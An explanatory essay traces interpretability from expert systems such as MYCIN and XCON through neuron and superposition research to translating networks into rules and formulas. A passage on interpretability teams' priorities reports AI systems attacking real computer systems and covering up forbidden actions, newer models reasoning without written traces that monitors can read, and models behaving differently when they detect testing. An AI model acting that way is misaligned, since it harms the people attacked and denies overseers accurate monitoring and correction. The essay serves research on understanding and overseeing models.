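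By 1993, Clancey preferred to call a rule's justification a design rationale, and no longer regarded it as an objective statement of why the rule is correct. He thought it should describe what had gone wrong when people used the previous version. He also said that if he could start again, he would give MYCIN to medical students and challenge them to find cases where it failed and explain why. Unlike reading a trace, this would test their understanding of the program and of medicine together.

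### The growth of XCON

The engineers who maintained XCON struggled with the number of rules, a different problem from the one MYCIN's builders had in explaining individual rules. Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer manufacturer, used XCON to check customers' orders and work out where each component should go in the cabinets. Technical editors had previously checked the orders by hand, which caused a bottleneck. John McDermott, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott who complained about program names), developed the system with several associates.

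Polit, a Digital employee, reports in *R1 And Beyond* that XCON had about 750 rules when it arrived at the company in 1980, about 1,000 when Digital's own engineers took over its maintenance, and later 2,500. By 1987 it had 6,200, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). About half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 each working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but Soloway and colleagues say it was becoming harder to change.

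Part of the difficulty is that one rule can change the effect of another, as the rule about guarantors did in the loan program. Suppose a system has a rule that puts any disk drive in the first cabinet with enough space, and an engineer adds a more specific rule that puts one new model of drive next to the processor. The new rule works, but in some customer orders the drive now takes the space that a power supply used to occupy. The power supply no longer fits, even though nobody changed the rule for power supplies and both rules for disk drives are easy to read.

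The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of rules. There are about 281,000 pairs among 750 rules and about 19 million among 6,200. In most pairs, the two rules never affect each other, but a maintainer has to know which ones do. *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* describes this as a general problem with the rule languages of the period. People could add a rule without editing the others, but new rules "invariably affected the prior performance of the system".

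Clancey reports that MYCIN's developers similarly changed their minds. At first they treated rules as pieces that anyone could change independently. By the late 1970s, he and a colleague thought that people had to design and maintain the rules as a whole.

XCON was too complex for one person, so Digital's engineers divided its rules into modules that let each maintainer specialise in some of the products. The company also developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor to XCON in it to make changes easier. These measures suggest that the engineers no longer understood the model as a whole, even though they could read any rule in it.

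It's less clear how much of the trouble came from using rules. Large programs of every kind are hard to maintain, and XCON had to keep up with a changing range of products. None of these projects built a neural network for the same job, so the reports can't show whether a network would have been easier to maintain. Engineers could have retrained a network on new orders without editing thousands of rules. But when XCON put a component in the wrong place, they could look for the rule responsible, which they couldn't have done with a network.

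### Why readable rules can remain opaque

XCON's rules were explicit, but Digital's first maintainers had to learn how to read them. Polit writes that most of them weren't experts in AI and that none had used XCON's programming language. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could take over. The company later set up a training programme, with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

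The sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is people's lack of technical training. The second is secrecy, when a company or government hides how a model works. COMPAS, the proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, is an example. The third is that a model's calculations can be of a scale or kind that people can't follow even with both access and training. Burrell was writing about machine learning, but XCON suggests that a sufficiently large set of handwritten rules can cause some of the same difficulty.

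A symbolic model helps most with opacity that comes from the model itself, but it does nothing about secrecy, as the Australian government's Robodebt scheme shows. From 2016, the scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. Payments depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied yearly totals. If people didn't provide details of their earnings, the scheme often spread the total evenly over the period it covered.

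Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income for the other 13 fortnights. The scheme would average their $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, treat them as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight they claimed benefits, and send them a bill.

Anyone who can divide can understand this rule, and a person who knew about it could have spotted the error at once. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the scheme's early letters were unclear and left out important information, and many people didn't know how officials had calculated their debts. In 2019, the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The model was already simple enough to understand, but the people it affected needed to be told the rule, and someone needed to check that it was right.

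## Laboratory studies of single neurons and features

The people who write an expert system decide what each rule is about, but nobody does this for the units of a trained network, usually called neurons, so researchers have to find out by experiment what each one does. They run thousands of inputs through the network and note which ones activate a neuron most strongly, or they change its activation and see how the output changes. If most neurons have one function that people can name, researchers can study a network piece by piece, much as an engineer reads a set of rules. At the end of 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether most neurons have such a function.

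### Neurons that seem to have several jobs

Much of the early work used InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers built in 2014 to recognise images. One well-known neuron in it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The label "cat" would be wrong whenever the neuron responded to a car, and its activity alone doesn't show which of the two is in the picture.

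Nick Cammarata worked on those early studies at OpenAI and later joined Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in language models seemed no easier. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

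### Storing three features in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known explanation, the superposition hypothesis, in 2022. They proposed that a network needs to represent more features, or properties of the input, than it has neurons. It does so by assigning each feature a direction in the space of activations and allowing the directions to overlap.

The smallest interesting case has three features and two neurons. The activations of two neurons are the coordinates of a point on a plane, so each feature can have its own direction on that plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

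- feature 1 is (1, 0)
- feature 2 is (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3 is (−0.5, −0.87)

A later unit reads a feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching coordinate of the feature and adding the results. If only feature 1 is present, the neurons' activations are 1 and 0, so the reading for feature 1 is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The reading for feature 2 is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, although feature 2 is absent. A ReLU turns this negative reading into zero.

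| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one feature is present. When two are present, each lowers the other's reading to 0.5, and when all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is 0.

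Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if features are rare. If each of the three features occurs in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 0.03% of inputs. If each occurs in half of all inputs, two or more occur together half the time.

A network can also fit more features into the same space, but it then makes more mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a network that stores five concepts in two neurons and might mistake "dog" and "heart" together for "apple". Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store 400 features in 30 neurons. When the features were rare enough, it stored more of them than it had neurons, and their directions formed regular shapes, including triangles like the one above.

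This leads to polysemantic neurons. Neuron 1 has an activation of −0.5 whenever feature 2 or feature 3 is present alone, even if one feature represents cats and the other cars. The pairing may be arbitrary, because many other arrangements would work almost as well. In that case, studying neurons one at a time is a mistake, and researchers should look for the directions that represent features.

### Sparse autoencoders and their faults

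A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for those directions. It takes a list x of the first network's activations and computes a score for each entry in a large dictionary of candidate features:

f = relu(Wx + b).

It then tries to rebuild the activations from those scores:

x̂ = Df + c.

Here W, b, D and c are numbers that training adjusts, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

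‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises high scores. The second penalty, whose strength is set by λ, teaches the autoencoder to describe each set of activations with only a few features. Researchers then look at the inputs that give a feature its highest scores and try to name it.

In 2023, Anthropic researchers used the method to divide a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that artificially activating a feature changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways, and that different models had largely the same features. The researchers could also look for fewer features to get a coarser description that was easier to understand, or for more features to get more detail.

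Because of this flexibility, the network alone doesn't determine the list of features. One dictionary may have a single entry for cars where a larger one has several, and no one can tell from the network's file which is correct.

A more serious fault is that the autoencoder's copy of the activations is imperfect. Researchers can test the copy by running a language model with it in place of the original activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at one layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying how features in different layers affect one another requires an autoencoder at each layer, which may do further damage. Bushnaq thought many people had missed how serious the damage was because papers reported it on a scale that made it look small.

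An explanation in terms of the dictionary leaves out whatever the network did with the missing information. In the replies, Leo Gao broadly agreed but added that a dictionary also needs to be judged by how well people can explain when its features become active. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that nobody knew how to evaluate these autoencoders, and guessed that they could be useful despite their errors.

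The three-feature example shows one way errors arise. Suppose an autoencoder has the right dictionary and reads each feature as the table describes. When features 1 and 2 are both present, it scores each at 0.5, so it rebuilds the activations at half their true strength. Different weights wouldn't solve this, because applying a ReLU to one weighted sum can't give the right score for every feature alone and every pair.

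Practical tests of autoencoders were also disappointing. In March 2025, Nanda's team reported that a simple linear classifier applied directly to a model's activations detected harmful requests better than one that used an autoencoder's features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's computation can be described about as sparsely using its own neurons as using an autoencoder's features. They used the neurons to trace circuits without training a second network.

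Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, also start from neurons but expect that some need to be separated into parts. Their method compares a neuron's weights with every word in the model's vocabulary, without running the model on any text. A neuron with one coherent concept matches a few words very strongly and the rest hardly at all, so the method rotates the weights to look for directions that do the same.

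### Cammarata's case against superposition

Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, misread the evidence that turned them away from neurons. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car in a combination of unrelated neurons so that later neurons could read it back out, and they presented the circuit the next year as an example of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he also now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

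Reinterpreting two examples doesn't show what most neurons do, but Cammarata also changed InceptionV1's design in ways that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. If a shortage of neurons forces unrelated features together, neurons in the smallest versions should mix the most unrelated features. Instead, they covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while neurons in larger versions covered particular kinds of car.

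This is good evidence that superposition wasn't the main reason for InceptionV1's messy last layer. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more things than a network that classifies photographs.

For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audit treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". By its estimate, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related ones, and about 7% have two related jobs. About 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.

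He attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new functions from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think the combination was arbitrary.

A sceptic could answer that people can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. Cammarata's best defence is that he can watch neurons during training and see whether the new responses develop from the old ones. Even a neuron with a sensible history can be hard to use in an explanation, because someone who finds it active still has to work out which of its functions it is performing.

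Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately also makes it easier for each pole to respond to only one feature. In the three-feature example, neuron 1 is positive only when feature 1 is present, while neuron 2 is positive only for feature 2 and negative only for feature 3. Three of the four poles therefore respond to one feature each, even though the network stores more features than it has neurons. A high proportion of such poles makes neurons easier to label, but it doesn't by itself refute superposition.

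*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

### How many neurons a model needs

In November 2026, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published measurements to support the essay. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture of experts, a kind of model that divides many of its neurons into groups called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), a component called a router chooses a few experts to use.

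Each neuron takes two weighted sums of its incoming signals, called the gate g and the up value u. Its activation is

a = u × g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ).

If the gate is well above zero, the fraction is close to g, and the activation is large unless u is small. If the gate is well below zero, the fraction is close to zero. For example, with u = −2, a gate of 3 gives an activation of about −5.7, and a gate of −3 gives about 0.3. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to a running total that later layers use as input. It adds a positive multiple of w when its activation is positive and a positive multiple of −w when its activation is negative, which is why Cammarata treats the two poles separately.

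Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest activations for each token, set the rest to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In each layer, they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

Loss measures how little probability a model gives to the tokens that come next. A model with a loss of 2 gives the right token a geometric average probability of about 13.5%. A rise of 2.9% takes the loss to 2.058 and lowers that probability to about 12.8%. This drop is modest, so most of the weak activations contribute little, at least to ordinary prediction. Someone explaining one output could begin with the strong activations.

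The measurement came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended it to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and found how many neurons had to be kept per token. The table shows the results for four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

| Family | Parameters in smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
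|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In every model family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons overall. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons in the model grew 36-fold. At one minute per neuron, a person would need nearly 4,800 hours to read descriptions of all the neurons the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token.

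Part of the increase may come from how the study set its limit. Larger models usually have lower losses, so a 2.9% rise is smaller in absolute terms for them, which makes the test stricter. The test also measures what a model needs to predict text well in general, and explaining one answer might require far fewer neurons.

The study also found that 7.8% understates how much of Goodfire's model is in use. The model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Including its neurons, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit.

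A router can also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If an expert receives only punctuation, one of its neurons may seem to respond only to semicolons because it never receives any words. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups made by a standard clustering program, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai didn't run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

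None of this contradicts Cammarata's estimate that 90% of poles have one main function, because a model could have a million neurons with one function each and still need hundreds of thousands of them at once.

### Describing when a neuron is active

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether neurons have functions that people can describe. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Suppose a neuron is active in sentences about Denver and in sentences about the Rocky Mountains. If its inputs and effects are similar in both cases, they belong to the same mode, even though the sentences share few words.

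Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for "tornado". Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

They then had AI agents run experiments on the neurons and write a short description of each, which they tested in several ways:

- A second model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
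- The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model worse, and then replaced its activations with ones guessed from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could possibly undo.
- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes the first test fairly easy. A description of the Colorado neuron as responding to "American places" would often pass, because most random passages aren't about American places. The second test is harder because it requires the right activation at each token and checks whether errors affect the model.

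All three results hold best for strong activations. This limitation matters less because the researchers found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3%. But an unusual behaviour might depend on many weak activations together, and short descriptions would explain it poorly.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a related problem. The title suggests that the data sets the difficulty, and the post itself asks which texts Goodfire used. People want to understand language models partly so that they can anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet. A description that works on ordinary web pages might fail on a prompt that someone has designed to get round a model's safeguards. The post suggests trying such prompts, along with gibberish, the instructions companies give their models, and patterns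 that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple standard, which is that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

The post reports no experiments, so it gives a reason to test the descriptions further but doesn't show that they fail. Training data also can't fully explain why some models are easier to interpret than others, because Cammarata's redesigned InceptionV1 had the same training data as the original and was much easier to interpret.

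### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron can be active in very different texts and still make the same contribution to all of them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John" to the model's answer. Someone who didn't know the program's name could mistake this for a clear case of polysemanticity. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron didn't mention the name "John".

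Shone and Dunlap, who did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, therefore studied what neurons contribute. They read each contribution with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) had introduced that July. The lens estimates how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the words the model is ready to produce. This effect varies with the text, so the lens averages it over many positions to get one fixed translation for each layer, which turns a neuron's list w into words such as "John".

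Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers, so researchers don't need a new vocabulary for each layer.

The result bears directly on superposition. In the three-feature example, neuron 1 holds −0.5 when feature 2 is present, so it adds −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25 to the readings for both feature 2 and feature 3. The reading for feature 3 is negative only because neuron 2 subtracts 0.75 from it. If language models relied heavily on arrangements like this, many neurons would add to unrelated concepts at once, but Shone and Dunlap rarely found one that did.

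The finding depends on the lens, though. Gurnee and colleagues describe the concepts it reveals as a small set on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. If a neuron contributes a concept the model could put into words and also does something else in that larger part, the lens may show only the concept. The average can also be inaccurate. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text contribute very noisy measurements. Their improved version groups similar activations, makes a separate estimate for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

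Researchers can test whether a neuron's label is useful without knowing whether it is complete. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activated them and what they contributed, then tested them on practical tasks. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output to a model changed the model's behaviour about as effectively as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. The labels are therefore accurate enough for some purposes, and researchers can use them without training anything.

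### From described parts to an explained whole

A complete set of accurate labels would still leave out how the neurons work together. The counting network for exclusive-or makes this easy to see. Its output is its first hidden unit, which counts the inputs that are on, minus twice its second, which is active only when both are. If someone changes "twice" to "once", the network computes

relu(x1 + x2) − relu(x1 + x2 − 1),

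which is 1 whenever at least one input is on. The descriptions of both hidden units are still correct, but the network now computes "or" instead of exclusive-or. Anyone who had only the descriptions couldn't tell the two networks apart.

Goodfire's modes include some connections, since they record what drives a neuron and what uses its output. But the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which form nearly 900 billion pairs. Most pairs may not matter, but someone has to find the ones that do, just as XCON's engineers had to find which pairs of rules mattered.

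Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could understand what each one contributed. This partly answers Ramsey and colleagues, who thought that a network with distributed storage has no identifiable part that holds a proposition. There may be no single part that does, but there are several parts with an understandable connection to the fact. Explaining the model's answer would also require showing how much each neuron added and why the total favoured that answer over the alternatives.

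Estimates of how much researchers understand vary widely because they measure different things. Cammarata's 90% is the share of poles that have one main function. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, put researchers' understanding of the inner workings of the best models at less than 0.01%. Both figures could be roughly right, just as someone might know most of the words in a foreign language and still be unable to follow a legal argument in it. Cammarata says that his findings aren't a full solution and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

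### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had been trying to explain networks completely by dividing them into understandable components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) reports that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now concentrates on work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at other levels of detail.

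One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Other reasons make the need for answers more urgent. Companies often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but newer models can do more without writing anything down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model from November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what was happening inside the models at the time.

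Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues, describes it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems directly. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda discussed research on models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. He said that pursuing near-complete understanding had been useless there, and that subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another had worked. This method doesn't require knowing how the model computes either set of activations.

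These decisions are weak evidence that complete explanations are impossible. A team that needs results within 18 months would probably set aside a ten-year project even if it expected the project to succeed. The decisions are better evidence about how much work such explanations take, since both teams had spent years on the problem and had strong reasons to solve it.

Lindsey says that translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text is proving more tractable, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools. An investigator who asks whether a model knew it was attacking a real company might get an answer this way without knowing what most of the model's neurons do. But the text has to be faithful to the activity, and a translator could produce a plausible sentence that isn't, like the program that imitated what game players said about their own moves. The team doesn't yet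 consider these tools reliable enough to be its main line of defence.

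## Attempts to turn networks into rules, formulas and programs

If symbolic models are easier to explain than networks, translating a network into symbols might explain it. Researchers have rewritten networks as decision trees, logical rules, trigonometric formulas and circuits small enough to draw on one page. Some translations reproduce every output but are far too long to read. Others are short and describe what the network does, but may be wrong about how it does it.

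### Exact trees

Once we know which units of a ReLU network are active, the rest of the calculation is multiplication and addition, so the network reduces to one linear formula. A decision tree can therefore test the units one after another and give the right formula at the end of each path. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network, meaning one whose signals never loop back, has a decision tree that matches its output on every input.

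The counting network for exclusive-or, y = relu(x1 + x2) − 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1), becomes:

- If x1 + x2 is 0 or less, output 0.
- If x1 + x2 is above 0 but no more than 1, output x1 + x2.
- If x1 + x2 is above 1, output 2 − x1 − x2.

Two units have four patterns of on and off, but only three can occur here, because any sum above 1 is also above 0. The difference network's tree outputs x1 − x2 if x1 is larger and x2 − x1 otherwise. The two trees give different outputs when both inputs are 0.5, as the networks do.

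These trees are short because the networks are tiny. Each extra unit can double the number of patterns, so five hidden units have up to 32 and 100 have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A network may use far fewer. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit splits the plane of possible inputs along a straight line, and 100 lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions. With 100 inputs or more, all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns can occur.

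Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, avoid most of this growth by building only the paths that training examples take. They tested their program, RENTT, on networks for small tables of data, such as measurements of iris flowers, and the trees matched the networks' outputs to within rounding error. Extrapolating from measured running times, they estimate that a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take between 3 and 30 minutes, while an earlier exact method would take around 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. If a new input activates a combination of units that no training example activated, the tree has no path for it, and the program must go back to the network to add one.

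By the same estimate, the tree for 10,000 neurons would need between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory, so nobody could read it. Its tests are also harder to interpret than those of an ordinary tree, because each one compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold. Monke and colleagues accept that such trees may be too complex to understand, and use them to calculate how much each input contributed to an output. Their scores differed from those of LIME and SHAP, though part of the difference may be due to different definitions of "importance".

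*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) works in the other direction, designing networks to represent decision trees. In these networks, M neurons represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, so 20 neurons are enough for a tree with over a million leaves. Writing out the tree in full therefore makes the model much larger. An exact tree proves that a network is equivalent to a symbolic model, but for most networks the tree would be harder to read than the weights.

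### Rules that imitate a network

A shorter tree has to tolerate some mistakes. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1995) introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, learns a tree from a network's answers. *X-TREPAN* (2015), which describes an extension of the method, sets out the steps:

1. Start with a tree that has a single leaf.
2. Pick the leaf that it seems most worthwhile to split.
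3. Draw a sample of examples for that leaf and have the network label them.
4. Choose a test that separates the labels well, and make a new leaf for each outcome.
5. Repeat until the tree reaches a size limit or has no leaves worth splitting.

An ordinary decision tree learner runs short of examples as the tree gets deeper, because each test splits them into smaller groups. TREPAN can generate more examples and use the network to label them, as *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) explains.

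TREPAN also uses an unusual kind of test, called m-of-n. For a loan, one such test might require at least two of three conditions: income above £30,000, no missed payments, and a guarantor. This saves space, since a 3-of-5 test covers ten different sets of three conditions. But *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) notes that these tests make the method harder to use when there are many inputs, and several later versions replaced them with ordinary tests.

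Researchers measure such a tree by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network. Craven and Shavlik report comprehensible trees with high fidelity. But fidelity depends on which inputs researchers count. If 2% of a bank's applicants are self-employed, a tree could disagree with the network on all of them and still have a fidelity of 98%. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) adds a statistical guarantee by estimating how many examples and tests the tree needs to keep its error low, and applies the method to language models in a study of gender bias. The guarantee covers inputs that resemble the sample, and the tree could still be wrong about every self-employed applicant without exceeding the allowed error.

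Rules with high fidelity may also reveal little about the network's internal computation. TREPAN uses only a network's outputs, so it couldn't tell the two exclusive-or networks apart if it were given only the four whole-number inputs. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) notes that extracted rules often approximate the boundary between a model's decisions without describing the computation that produced it.

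Some methods examine the network's internal workings. Sawant and Krejčí describe NeSyFOLD, a program for image networks that uses the last convolutional layer, whose filters scan for patterns. It records whether each filter is on or off for each training image, then learns rules from these records. It names each filter by comparing the places where the filter responds with objects that people have outlined. One rule classifies a picture as a bedroom if the network detects a bed and a pillow but no sink.

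A similar program for another kind of image network produced the rule that a picture shows a bathroom if the network detects no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. By itself, this rule would classify a beach as a bathroom. It may work well on a collection of indoor scenes, because the absence of these objects distinguishes bathrooms from the other rooms in that collection, but few people would accept it as an explanation of how anything recognises a bathroom.

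### What rounding removes

Turning a network's numbers into "on" and "off" can also change what it computes. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) shows this with networks designed to be translated into logic. One unit has five inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false. It multiplies them by the weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6, adds the products and subtracts 12. If the result is positive, the unit counts as true.

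When all five inputs match the signs of their weights, the result is 18 − 12 = 6. A mismatch on an input with a weight of 6 or −6 lowers the result by 12, which makes the unit false. A mismatch on one of the other three lowers it by only 4, so the unit stays true with one of these mismatches but not with two.

The usual translation drops weights that are too small and treats the rest as equally important. At best, it turns this unit into a single rule that requires all five conditions, which accepts only one of the four input combinations that make the unit true. Baugh and colleagues instead use three rules that together match the unit exactly. Each requires both important conditions and a different pair of the other three. TREPAN's notation would express this as two required conditions and a 2-of-3 test.

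The method can always find an exact set of rules for a unit of this kind if its inputs are strictly true or false. Most versions of the model still round the weights in the next layer, so the translation of the whole network is closer to the original but does not always match it. The number of rules can also grow, because a unit with many small weights might tolerate thousands of combinations of mismatches, each of which would need its own rule.

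### A network that became a formula

The most complete translation so far is of a network that does modular addition. This kind of addition works like a clock, where five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock because the count starts again at 12. Modulo 113, the count starts again at 113, so 100 + 20 = 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), which uses the same task, trains its networks on a random 30% of these pairs and tests them on the rest.

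Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that had learned this task. They found that the networks turned addition into rotation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the algorithm, which uses angles of the form ωa, where ω = 2πk/113 for some whole number k:

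1. Represent a by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and b by cos(ωb) and sin(ωb).
2. Combine them with the identities cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb) and sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(ω(a + b − c)), which a similar identity produces from the results of step 2.

If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1. Every other answer scores less.

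With k = 1, the margin is tiny, because an answer that is wrong by 1 still scores 0.9985. The networks therefore add up the scores for several values of k, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares to several circles turning at different speeds. If a network uses k = 1 and k = 40, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer, which is off by 3, scores 1.91. The margin is then nearly 60 times larger than with k = 1 alone. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight values in use.

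Nanda and colleagues checked their account by examining the weights and activations and by testing the effect of removing parts of the computation. They also followed how the algorithm developed during training. The network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the rotations, and finally removed what it had memorised. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result.

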